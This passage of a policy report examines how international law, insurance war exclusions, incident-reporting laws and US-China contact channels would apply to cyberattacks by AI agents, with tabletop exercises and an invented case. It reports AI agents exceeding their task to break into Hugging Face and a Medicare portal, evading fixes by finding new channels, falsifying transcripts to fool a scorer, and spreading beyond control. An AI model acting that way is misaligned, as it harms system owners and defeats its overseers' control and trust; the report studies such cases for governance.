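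Whether intention matters is less settled, and the question is more important when an AI agent chooses the steps. Most of the Tallinn experts thought intention irrelevant. One of their examples was a spying operation that unexpectedly does serious damage to the other country's infrastructure, and an AI agent could plausibly go wrong in the same way. But in a 2003 case about attacks on shipping in the Persian Gulf, the court considered whether Iran had specifically meant to hit American vessels. *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* argues that AI strengthens the case for judging by effects, because opaque systems make states of mind hard and sometimes impossible to establish. This is a good argument against a state that blames its own agent for exceeding orders, but it does not help a victim who cannot attribute the attack to any state.

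Article 51 does not specify that the attacker must be a state. The court suggested in 2004 that the attacker must be one, but the UN Security Council had already recognised the right of self-defence after al-Qaeda's attacks of 11 September 2001. Many governments now accept self-defence against non-state groups, though they disagree about using force in a country whose government did nothing wrong.

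A victim also has to convince its allies. Roll Call's *The Law of Cyber Self-Defense Is Far From Clear* (2015) quotes the analyst Benjamin Brake, who expected a victim to face arguments over whether the damage was grave enough and whether the hackers' acts could legally be attributed to a state. Technical proof of the hackers' identity would not be enough to win either argument.

### Adding small attacks together

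If no single AI attack in a month is serious enough to be an armed attack, some lawyers would assess them together. The International Court of Justice has considered this approach at least twice. In 1986 it asked whether border raids on Honduras and Costa Rica amounted "singly or collectively" to an armed attack, and in 2003 it found that the incidents in the Gulf did not amount to one even when taken together. The court therefore seems to accept the approach, but it has never found that a series of small attacks amounted to an armed attack.

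The Tallinn Manual adds incidents together only if they are related and were carried out by the same party, or by parties acting together. France's position is similar. The technical work of linking incidents therefore has legal consequences. Twenty attacks that each kill one person may amount to an armed attack if one army carries them out, but they are 20 separate crimes if they are the work of 20 unconnected gangs using the same downloaded tool.

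Doubts about individual links also add up. Suppose investigators are 80% sure that each of 20 attacks belongs to the campaign, and the doubts are independent. They should expect about 16 to belong, but the chance that all 20 do is about 1% (0.8^20). A government should therefore base its claim on the attacks it can link with confidence, and leave the others out of the death toll it gives to allies.

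NATO adopted a version of this idea in June 2021, when its leaders declared that significant malicious cyber activities might, in certain circumstances, together amount to an armed attack. Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, could then apply. The members decide this case by case, according to Defense Daily's *NATO Agrees To New Cyber Defense Policy* (2021). Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, the NATO official responsible for cybersecurity, repeated in December 2026 that a large-scale cyberattack could be grounds for invoking the article, according to UNN's *NATO engages OpenAI and Microsoft amid cyber threats from Russia and China* (2026). The Ukrainian news site European Pravda (2026) reported that he also warned of private actors, some working for states and others for themselves.

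NATO has not said how much cyber activity would be enough to invoke Article 5. In July 2025, it condemned Russian cyber activity but promised only to use "the full range of capabilities" against such threats (NATO, 2025). Leaving the threshold unstated makes it harder for an attacker to stay just below it, but it also means a member under attack cannot be sure of help. Albania, a NATO member, considered invoking Article 5 after Iran's cyberattack in 2022 but decided against it.

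NATO members have invoked Article 5 of their treaty once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so in principle it can cover attacks by non-state groups. Invoking it commits each member only to the action it considers necessary, which could mean sending engineers rather than fighting. A member that feels threatened can also ask for consultations under Article 4 without claiming that an armed attack has occurred.

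### When an armed conflict exists

Whether a state has the right to use force and whether an armed conflict exists are separate questions. The International Committee of the Red Cross's opinion paper *How is the term “armed conflict” defined in international humanitarian law?* describes armed conflict as a state of hostilities that does not depend on anyone declaring or recognising a war, so a president cannot create one by announcing it or avoid one by calling it something else.

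Most lawyers start from the Yugoslavia tribunal's definition in the Tadić case, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and Armed Conflicts*. Under that definition, an armed conflict exists when states resort to armed force against each other, or when there is protracted armed violence between a government and an organised armed group or between such groups.

The threshold for an armed conflict between states is low, and in the ICRC's view even a brief clash is enough. A cyber operation that physically destroyed another state's equipment could probably start one, but lawyers disagree about whether an operation that only disabled computers could. They also disagree about which operations within a conflict count as "attacks", which must not target civilians. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* notes that the Tallinn experts could not agree whether an operation counts if it stops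 something from working without physically damaging it, and that their rule leaves open whether an operation counts if an AI system started it and no human selected the target.

For a conflict with a non-state group, the violence has to be intense and the group organised. Judges assess intensity from the number and length of clashes, the weapons, the casualties and destruction, and whether the government had to send the army instead of the police. Riots and isolated attacks do not qualify. In 2008, in the case of Ljube Boškoski, a former interior minister of Macedonia, the Yugoslavia tribunal sorted the signs of organisation into five groups:

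- a command structure
- the ability to carry out organised operations
- logistics, such as supplies, recruits and communications
- enough discipline to apply the basic rules of humane treatment
- the ability to speak with one voice, for example to agree on a ceasefire

The classification matters because in an armed conflict soldiers may kill enemy fighters in circumstances where police would have to try to arrest them. Both sides must also follow the law of war, and their members can commit war crimes.

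### Could AI agents be an organised armed group?

Scholars have written about related questions. Radin and a co-author (2017) examined autonomous weapons and the threshold for conflicts with non-state groups. Lewis, a legal scholar, argues that international law essentially assumes that legal agents are human beings. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) found almost universal agreement in AI laws and policies that AI systems are legal objects, even when they "go rogue". No well-known work seems to argue that AI agents alone could be a party to a conflict, so the comparison that follows is this report's own.

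The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 showed two of the five signs. Hundreds of them coordinated on one operation. They also had a form of logistics, since they found a new way to exchange messages within two days of OpenAI's repairs.

The agents had no command structure. A group can have one without a conventional army's ranks, but someone has to be able to give orders that others follow, and no agent could do this reliably. For the same reason, no agent could speak for the group. If a government had offered a ceasefire on their message board, no agent could have committed the others to it.

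Rebel groups are seldom legal persons in the country they are fighting, yet the Geneva Conventions bind them without changing their status. The lack of legal personality is therefore a weaker objection than it seems. But the rules, like the doctrine of command responsibility, assume that a group consists of people who can have duties. A commander who fails to stop war crimes can go to prison, and a group made up only of AI agents would have no one to punish in this way. That would be a serious gap in enforcement, though the tribunal's test does not formally require a commander who can be punished.

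The ability to obey the law is harder to judge. The tribunal looked at whether a group could apply the basic rules, and many human groups with that ability have broken them. A language model can explain the Geneva Conventions and could refrain from attacking a hospital. A few of the July agents showed restraint, but they could not make the others comply. They also could not have cared for wounded people or held prisoners.

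On these facts the agents were not an organised armed group, and since they hurt nobody, the required violence was missing too. Future agents with a stable hierarchy and control of weapons would be harder to exclude, because the test depends on facts. But it is unclear what a government would gain from the classification, since it can already delete software and seize servers under ordinary law. The classification would mainly free it to treat data centres as military targets, which would endanger the people who work there.

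AI agents create a more immediate problem when very few people run them. The tribunal's test comes from a time when sustained violence needed many people, and those people needed organisation. The lone hacker who attacked more than 1,200 websites in autumn 2026 needed neither. If someone like him shut down hospitals for months, the deaths might match those of a small insurgency, but he would still be a criminal because one person is not a group. That is probably right as long as police can reach him.

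Governments are not rushing to change these rules. Most states think existing international law governs military AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* (2025) from the Lieber Institute, a centre at the US military academy at West Point. The institute's later article *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025) acknowledges that gaps and friction remain in applying the law to cyber operations. Experts were still holding workshops in spring 2026 for the institute's planned *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*.

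### Costa Rica declares an emergency and speaks of war

In April 2022 Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang, attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry. The ministry shut down its systems and postponed the tax filing deadline, according to sources listed in *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*, a case page from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre. The outgoing president refused to pay a reported $10 million ransom. His successor, Rodrigo Chaves, took office on 8 May and declared a national emergency at his first government council, as The Record's *Costa Rica’s new president declares state of emergency after Conti ransomware attack* (2022) reported.

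About a week later Chaves said the country was "at war" with Conti, which had by then broken into 27 government institutions, according to Tech Newsday's *Costa Rica “At War” With Conti Ransomware Hackers* (2022). Costa Rica has had no army since 1948, and nobody treated the statement as a legal claim. When Chaves announced the emergency decree, he called the attackers criminals and terrorists and said the decree would let the country respond to the attacks as crimes.

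The declaration did not end the attacks. On 31 May another gang, Hive, hit the public health service, which had to disconnect its digital records and postpone many appointments. Conti broke up that spring, but mainly because its support for Russia's invasion of Ukraine had led to a leak of its internal messages and made victims wary of paying. Two days before Chaves took office, the United States offered up to $10 million for information about Conti's leaders, and in 2023 it gave Costa Rica $25 million for cybersecurity. The emergency helped the government act quickly at home, but there is little sign that calling the attacks a war achieved anything more.

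Some senators called North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures an act of war, but President Obama called it "cybervandalism". He still imposed sanctions on North Korea, since sanctions do not require a war.

### What a name can cost: Merck and the war exclusions

A government's choice of words can also affect who pays for the damage, because most insurance policies exclude war. The drug maker Merck faced this problem after the NotPetya attack, which allied governments blamed on Russia. The malware infected 10,000 of Merck's machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Merck Cyberattack Damages Don't Fall Within Policy Exclusion for 'Hostile/Warlike Action'* (2023).

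Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by any government or sovereign power. A New Jersey court ruled for Merck in 2021, and an appeals court agreed on 1 May 2023. The judges read the exclusion narrowly, as courts generally do, and held that a hostile or warlike act required more than ill will, according to K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders, Focus Turns to Insurers* (2023). The exclusion did not cover a cyberattack on a nonmilitary company, even if a government had launched it, so Merck could win without disputing Russia's role.

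The case initially involved more than 30 insurers, and eight remained when it settled on confidential terms in January 2024, according to Claims Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). The state supreme court was due to hear arguments a few days later, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2024). The appeals ruling stood, but the settlement left other companies without a decision from the state's highest court.

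Insurers had already begun to rewrite their policies. In August 2022 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, warned its members that state-backed attacks might occur "outside of a war involving physical force" (Insurance Journal, *Lloyd's Insurers Must Exclude Catastrophic State-Backed Cyber-Attacks*, 2022). From 31 March 2023 it required standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from war, declared or not, and from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a state's security or its ability to function (Browne Jacobson, *State-backed cyber attacks*).

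These exclusions depend on attribution to a state. Mallesons' *Lloyd's of London announces cyber attack insurance exclusions* explains that, under one model clause, the main evidence is an attribution by the government of the country where the affected computers are, although other evidence counts too. A minister who blames a foreign state may therefore help an insurer avoid paying that minister's own citizens. If the government stays silent, the company and its insurer have to argue about who the attacker was with much less evidence than an intelligence agency has.

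The wording varies between policies. The Lloyd's Market Association's *Cyber War & Cyber Operation Clauses Updated* (2023) announced two versions of each model clause. One omits attribution, so insurers need Lloyd's permission to use it in standalone policies. Simmons & Simmons' *State sponsored cyber-attacks and insurance* says many other versions have followed.

The model clauses define a cyber operation as one carried out by or on behalf of a state, according to Bradley's *Four New Cyber War Exclusions from Lloyd's Market Association* (2022). An attack that a private company's AI agents carried out without instructions would fall outside that definition, however much damage it did. A politician loosely calling the attack "war" should not change this, but it could encourage insurers to dispute claims. The clauses also include broad terms such as "insurrection" and "usurped power". Bradley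 thinks these might cover a group like Hamas, which a US appeals court had held was not a sovereign state for the purposes of an older exclusion. An insurer would have trouble applying either term to a set of AI agents.

### Naming early or waiting

Naming an attack early can help a government act while the attack is still going on. An emergency declaration may let it spend money, borrow specialists or order companies to disconnect systems. Naming the attack may also attract help. When the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said on 30 November 2026 that AI tools had enabled an attack on his government's welfare department, he promised to push for international safeguards, and Canada offered to work with him the same day.

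Waiting can also hide how serious a slow series of attacks has become. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, observes that cyberattacks have almost always been tactical, partly because few experts can run sophisticated attacks on a large scale. He expects AI agents to ease that shortage. If he is right, governments will see more long series of attacks in which no single incident looks like the start of a crisis.

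The main argument for waiting is that the government could be wrong. If a government had blamed a foreign power for the Hugging Face break-in before OpenAI came forward, it would have accused that power of an American company's failed test. Calling the attacks a "war" also creates pressure to retaliate, and the accused state may prepare for an attack nobody has planned.

Public alarm does damage of its own. When a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut a major US fuel pipeline in May 2021, drivers rushed to fill their tanks and thousands of petrol stations ran out. Officials may have had such reactions in mind after the outages of November 2026, when Vice President JD Vance said he saw no crisis coming but that the government had to be "prepared for everything", according to Anews' *No crisis coming, but we must be prepared for everything* (2026). But if reassurance later proves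 wrong, people may ignore the next statement.

Governments can get most of the benefits of naming a conflict early without most of the risks. They can declare an emergency for a fixed period, describe the harm and the tools, and publish indicators without identifying an attacker. They can wait to use the term "armed attack" or name a state until they have evidence that allies can check. This approach would fail only if they needed military help before they had that evidence, and they usually need engineers more urgently than soldiers.

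### An invented case: 30 days, 12 deaths and no state

Suppose that over 30 days AI agents disrupt 40 organisations in one country. Eight patients die after hospital systems fail, and four other people die because a dispatch program sends ambulances to the wrong addresses. Shared credentials link 34 of the incidents, including all those that caused deaths. The agents belong to a private laboratory abroad, which had set them a research task, and nobody told them to attack. Some also run on stolen cloud accounts in two other countries.

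| Question | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Can analysts give the incidents one label? | Yes, for 34 of them | The other six may be ordinary faults |
| Has a state illegally used force? | No | The ban binds states, and no state acted |
| Has the country suffered an armed attack? | Probably not | The deaths might be enough if added together, but there is neither a state nor an organised group behind them |
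| Is there an armed conflict between states? | No | No state has used armed force against another |
| Is there an armed conflict with a non-state group? | No | The agents lack a command structure, and there has been no sustained fighting |
| Can the government declare an emergency? | Yes, if its own law allows | People are dying and essential services are failing |
| Does an exclusion for state-backed attacks apply? | No | The operator is a private company |

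Some lawyers would call this an armed attack, because a missile strike that killed 12 people would probably count as one. Even then, self-defence permits force only if nothing milder would work. But here the laboratory can stop its own agents, and the cloud companies can close the stolen accounts. If the government instead bombed a data centre abroad, it would start an armed conflict with the country hosting it.

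The case would be harder if one of the host governments refused to act. The victim could accuse that government of failing to stop harm from its territory, and might plead necessity to justify disabling the servers remotely. Some governments accept the use of force against non-state attackers when the host state is "unwilling or unable" to stop them. Those governments might go further and use force, but the doctrine is disputed even for human groups.

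Now suppose that on day 45 investigators recover the agents' message board and find that a foreign intelligence officer had been posting assignments there, including the one that led agents to the hospitals. The same 12 deaths might count as an armed attack, and the two states might already be in an armed conflict. The hospitals' insurers might also have grounds to refuse the claims.

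## Exercises, reporting duties and contact channels for an AI-caused attack

Officials in the invented case learned on day 45 that a foreign intelligence officer had been steering the agents. By then they could already have chosen the wrong response. Researchers have rehearsed such choices in table-top exercises, in which officials and experts play ministers in a made-up crisis. The players often lacked a reliable account of what had happened, the power to shut something down, or a contact abroad. Some laws and one diplomatic agreement now address parts of this problem.

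### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

Over two months starting in spring 2025, RAND ran the same two-hour exercise four times with different players. The players acted as cabinet-level officials advising the US president (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). There were 50 players in all: 7 current or former senior decision-makers, 10 current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

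The players first heard that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible.

In the second half, set a week later, a briefing told the players that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. Nobody controlled them, they did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

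In the first half, every group argued about who was responsible, and their advice depended heavily on the answer. The table shows what they advised when they blamed each of the three main suspects, and adds what could go wrong if they had blamed the wrong one.

| Suspect | Players' advice | Danger if the suspect is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | War with a country that the same agents may be attacking |
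| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China | A hunt for people who do not exist while the agents spread |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks | If China was the attacker, it learns what the defenders know |

The players found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible: strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attackers might have entered, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they did not know which machines were most at risk, or whether the government could shut down only those. They also favoured more aggressive action because they feared further attacks, at the stage when they knew least about whom to act against.

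### Why a response to a hostile state can be wrong for a rogue AI

A government that suspects a foreign state has reasons to keep its findings secret, move forces and threaten retaliation. If the attacker is actually a rogue AI, each of these responses could make it harder to stop. Secrecy would keep other countries from finding the agents on their own networks. Military moves would alienate the governments whose hosting companies could switch the agents off. A retaliatory cyberattack might disrupt the work of engineers in China who were trying to contain the same problem.

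Investigators sometimes leave a human spy inside a network for a while to learn what the spy wants. Waiting like this can be ruinous if the intruder is an AI that is copying itself. If it starts on 100 machines and the number doubles every 12 hours, it will be on about 1.6 million after a week.

Mistaking a deliberate attack for an accident is also dangerous. A state that attacked on purpose could claim that its AI agents had escaped, then use the offer of cooperation to learn how the defenders were tracking them. The players therefore had good reason to want to know whether an attack was accidental or intentional, but a hostile state would not hand over honest records.

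In the second half, all four groups wanted to counterattack but did not know how. They also wanted a back channel to China, set up in advance. Two groups discussed whether the public should help. Some players thought the public might have to destroy dangerous machines, and others feared civilians would smash equipment that engineers needed for the recovery.

### European officials and a model their government had paid for

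*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which human criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer. RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian institute Mila developed the exercises, and 15 to 20 senior officials took part in each of three sessions, in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

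That gave the players some power over the company, but using it meant admitting that the government had backed a dangerous product. They also could not test the model independently and had to rely on the developer's assessment of the risks. In the second half, a rival released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Pressuring FlowGPT's developer then achieved little, because criminals could switch to the new model.

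The officials debated whether they were in a national crisis when they could have been responding to it. They wanted governments to agree in advance on what counts as a national crisis. They also disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, possibly with adversaries. The American players had faced a similar choice over China.

### "Are we at war?"

*A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, 2025) describes three games run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington. In each, a cyberattack on the United States coincided with a crisis abroad. At the end, the organisers asked the players whether the country was at war.

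| Suspected attacker | Attack | Deaths | Confidence in the attribution | Players who said yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Winter blackouts | A few, indirectly | Very low | 6 of 10 |
| China | Poisoned drinking water in Chicago | Tens | Low | 9 of 11 |
| Iran | Breach of the Hoover Dam | Thousands | High | 8 of 9 |

In the Russia game, one security company blamed the Russian government, another blamed activist hackers, and the NSA had not reached a conclusion. Six players still thought the country was at war. In the China game, players did not seem to think the poisoning alone amounted to war, but they thought it did when combined with the blockade of Taiwan and the disruption of US military communications.

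Uncertainty did restrain the players when they chose a response. One said they needed to "hurry up and wait", meaning they had to look forceful while stalling until they knew whom to blame. Players with cyber expertise also warned that a counterattack on Russian infrastructure might take weeks to prepare.

The players did not ask what the attacker had intended. When the organisers raised the question, most said that intent didn't matter, especially after thousands of deaths. If real officials reasoned the same way, they could respond to a company's runaway agent as they would to an enemy. No game tested this, because a state was the likely culprit in every scenario.

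CSIS ran a different kind of game on 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in. Members of two House committees defended US transport networks against an AI agent playing China during a crisis over Taiwan. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes how the agent attacked ports first, then whatever the humans had left undefended, including the data in logistics software. In the scenario, a disruption of three to five days was enough to help China, because American leaders would lose time working out whether they were seeing a signal, preparations for war or the start of an attack.

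### How far to trust the exercises

The votes in the CSIS games are less precise than they look. If the Russia and Iran groups had been equally inclined to vote yes, chance would still put the Iran group at least this far ahead about 18% of the time. The real uncertainty is greater, because the players debated before voting and the scenarios differed in several ways. The deadliest attack came from the weakest opponent, so the games cannot separate the effect of the death toll on players' willingness to use force from the effect of the opponent's weakness. Harding and colleagues acknowledge this and propose 30 to 40 further games that would vary one factor at a time.

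RAND's groups also varied a lot. Nine of the 12 players in one run were junior analysts, while the players in another were all current or former officials. RAND invited many of them because of their interest in AI, so they may have taken a rogue AI more seriously than an ordinary cabinet would.

The designers' assumptions matter even more. RAND's players learned from a briefing, after a week of scenario time, that AI agents were responsible. OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents with the Hugging Face break-in, even though it had their logs. A real cabinet might not get a clear answer for months. The Red Kraken agent could play Beijing only as its documents and scoring rules allowed.

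The exercises are therefore weak evidence of what a government would do, but they are better at showing which preparations are missing. If experienced officials cannot say who can shut down a class of machines, someone should find out before a crisis, even if the scenario is improbable.

### Laws that make AI developers report

Players in an exercise learn about the attack in a briefing, but a real government has to learn about it from someone. Most general cyber reporting rules require victims to report attacks, and several newer laws put that duty on AI developers.

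| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU fundamental-rights duties; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
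| EU code of practice | Companies that signed its safety and security chapter | The same events, and serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police |
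| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Incidents defined much as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. California's threshold for a frontier model is ten times higher. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

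California counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.
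- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

The July break-in might fit the last of these, since the agents had learned to falsify their transcripts during a hacking test. But they were trying to fool an automated scorer that did not exist, and lawyers could dispute whether that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. If it did, and the reporting period began when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July, the company had until 4 August to report. It is unclear whether OpenAI filed a report.

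### What the laws would have required in the Medicare case

OpenAI discovered its agents' access to the Medicare portal in August 2026 and told Australia on 10 September. None of the four rules clearly required it to notify Australia.

The EU's AI Act alone probably required no report. Nobody is known to have died, access to a portal is not serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, and EU fundamental-rights law would rarely protect Australians' records in Australia. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, has a category for cybersecurity breaches that fits better. If that category covers a break-in by a model as well as an attack on one, a report to Brussels was due between 6 August and 5 September, depending on the day of discovery. The duty is also less certain if the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not put on the European market.

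**California.** SB 53 covers unreleased models, but the case does not seem to meet any of the law's four definitions of a reportable incident, because nobody was hurt and there is no public evidence that the agents deceived OpenAI. If it had qualified, the deadline for reporting it to the state would have fallen between 16 August and 15 September.

New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. It would have required qualifying incidents to be reported to the state within three days, but this case probably would not have met its definition either.

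All the fixed deadlines start only when the developer learns of the incident, so they could have shortened OpenAI's delay in telling Australia, but not the weeks before OpenAI noticed the access. Australia's own data-breach law would not have solved this problem, because it requires the organisation that holds the data to notify, and that organisation may not know that anyone has accessed it.

A simple rule would work better in cases like this. A developer whose agent enters someone else's system without permission would have to tell the owner within a few days of finding out, whether or not anyone was hurt. This would produce some trivial reports, but the owner could then preserve its logs.

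### What governments still would not hear

According to Delo's autumn 2026 commentary *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, no US federal law or regulation requires AI developers to report safety incidents to the government, and bills that would require this have stalled in Congress. The accord on super intelligence that leading companies signed at the White House commits them to find and fix safety problems, but sets no reporting deadlines and does not require them to tell a regulator about them. A separate Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report incidents, but it has no regulatory powers.

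Even where a duty exists, companies may not agree on what it covers. The Future Society (2026), a nonprofit that works on AI governance, found that definitions of "AI incidents" are inconsistent. According to the Paris Peace Forum (2026), the biggest gap is in evidence of how attackers misuse AI, because model companies, security firms and victims each see only part of an attack. Governments have put more effort into testing what models can do before release than into gathering this evidence.

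In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) want the EU to monitor autonomous cyber operations in real time. This could give warning before any developer's reporting deadline passes. It would also cost much more than collecting reports and raise the question of whose traffic the authorities may watch.

### The US-China incident channel

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a channel for incidents and hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses the term "SI" and the Chinese one "AI". Both governments promised to hold the next exchange by the end of November.

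The announcement left out most of what an official would need to use the channel. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked who would be at each end of the channel and whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements also did not explain what should happen after an alert.

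The channel was apparently still unfinished in mid-November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the coming talks in Shenzhen would create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there for an hour on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in major military decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included that agreement.

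By early December there seemed to be no public report that either government had used the channel. It was also unclear whether the dialogue had held its own session in November or whether the leaders' conversation was meant to count as one. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

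A working channel would be most useful if one country's AI agents got into the other's sensitive infrastructure. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. A quick call could at least provide the agents' internet addresses and the name of the company running them. The other government could check those details against its own records, which would make them more convincing than a denial.

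A government can pass on only what it knows. From 11 to 20 July, OpenAI did not know whose agents were inside Hugging Face, and the US government presumably did not either. If the victim had been a Chinese company, an American official answering a call from the Chinese government might have sincerely denied American involvement and been wrong. Delo similarly argues that both governments first have to get the information from their own companies.

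A contact channel also needs someone to answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two countries need a habit of talking before a crisis. Officials who have exchanged minor reports for a year will find it easier to judge whether an alarming one is genuine.

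### Containing an attack across borders

The least disruptive way to stop an agent is for its operator to switch it off, as OpenAI did. If the operator is unknown or the agent has moved to other machines, hosting companies can close the accounts it uses. If they close the wrong account, a customer loses some hours of service. If the agent is using stolen accounts, the legitimate owners also lose access.

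Police have some experience of removing malicious software in many countries at once. In January 2021, authorities from eight countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a criminal network of hijacked computers. They redirected the infected machines to police servers and later sent them a file that removed the malware. The operation worked, but it took about two years to prepare, and Emotet returned within a year. Police would not have that much time against AI agents that could rent new servers in minutes. Police would also have to alter software on private machines without the owners' consent.

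RAND's players wanted the power to shut down selected classes of machines, possibly with physical switches built into robots and vehicles. This would require a list of the machines in use and cooperation from manufacturers, many of them foreign. The switches would also be a target, because an attacker who gained control of them could stop every ambulance of a certain make. Some players raised concerns about civil rights.

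Disconnecting a whole data centre is quicker but less precise. It may also run systems for hospitals, shops and government offices, and the government would need to know which of them could manage without it. A country can go further and cut itself off from the internet, as Egypt did for five days in 2011. The OECD estimated the direct cost at no less than $90 million. A modern economy that depends on online payments and cloud software would lose far more. Agents already inside the country could continue on domestic networks, and engineers there would lose contact with foreign experts.

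The internet has no single off switch because it consists of tens of thousands of networks with separate owners, and a shutdown would fail if a few large countries stayed connected. Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote RAND's report on the exercise, has since studied three last resorts: a global internet shutdown, software designed to hunt down the rogue AI, and electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions high above the Earth. He found serious drawbacks in all of them. The pulses could destroy the power grids that people need to survive, and the hunter software might also get out of control.

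These costs are a reason to act early, while an attack is still confined to a few machines. But the evidence is weakest then, and if a government asks foreign companies to disconnect paying customers on a hunch, those companies will soon be less willing to help.

### Decisions that nobody clearly has the authority to make

The US cyber response plan does not settle several decisions that an AI-caused attack would require:

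- **Ordering a developer or cloud company to stop agents.** The Communications Act of 1934 lets a president close wire communications facilities in a war or under threat of one. Whether that covers a data centre running a private company's agents is untested. In the EU, the Commission can have a provider restrict or withdraw a model from the market, but that procedure was not designed for a single night.
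- **Deciding that an attack was uninstructed.** The US agencies have defined the term, but no body has the task of examining an operator's records and certifying the result to other governments.
- **Telling a foreign victim.** No law clearly obliged OpenAI, or the US government, to tell Australia about the Medicare access.
- **Answering the US-China channel.** Neither government has publicly named the office responsible. Chinese oversight of AI is divided among at least four agencies, according to Delo.
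- **Approving containment in several countries.** A court or minister can authorise a shutdown at home. If agents are running in 20 countries, no international body can order all 20 to act, and one refusal could leave the agents a refuge.
- **Declaring that the agents are gone.** The US agencies' October practices leave this check to the operator, and OpenAI's own repairs in July failed within a day.
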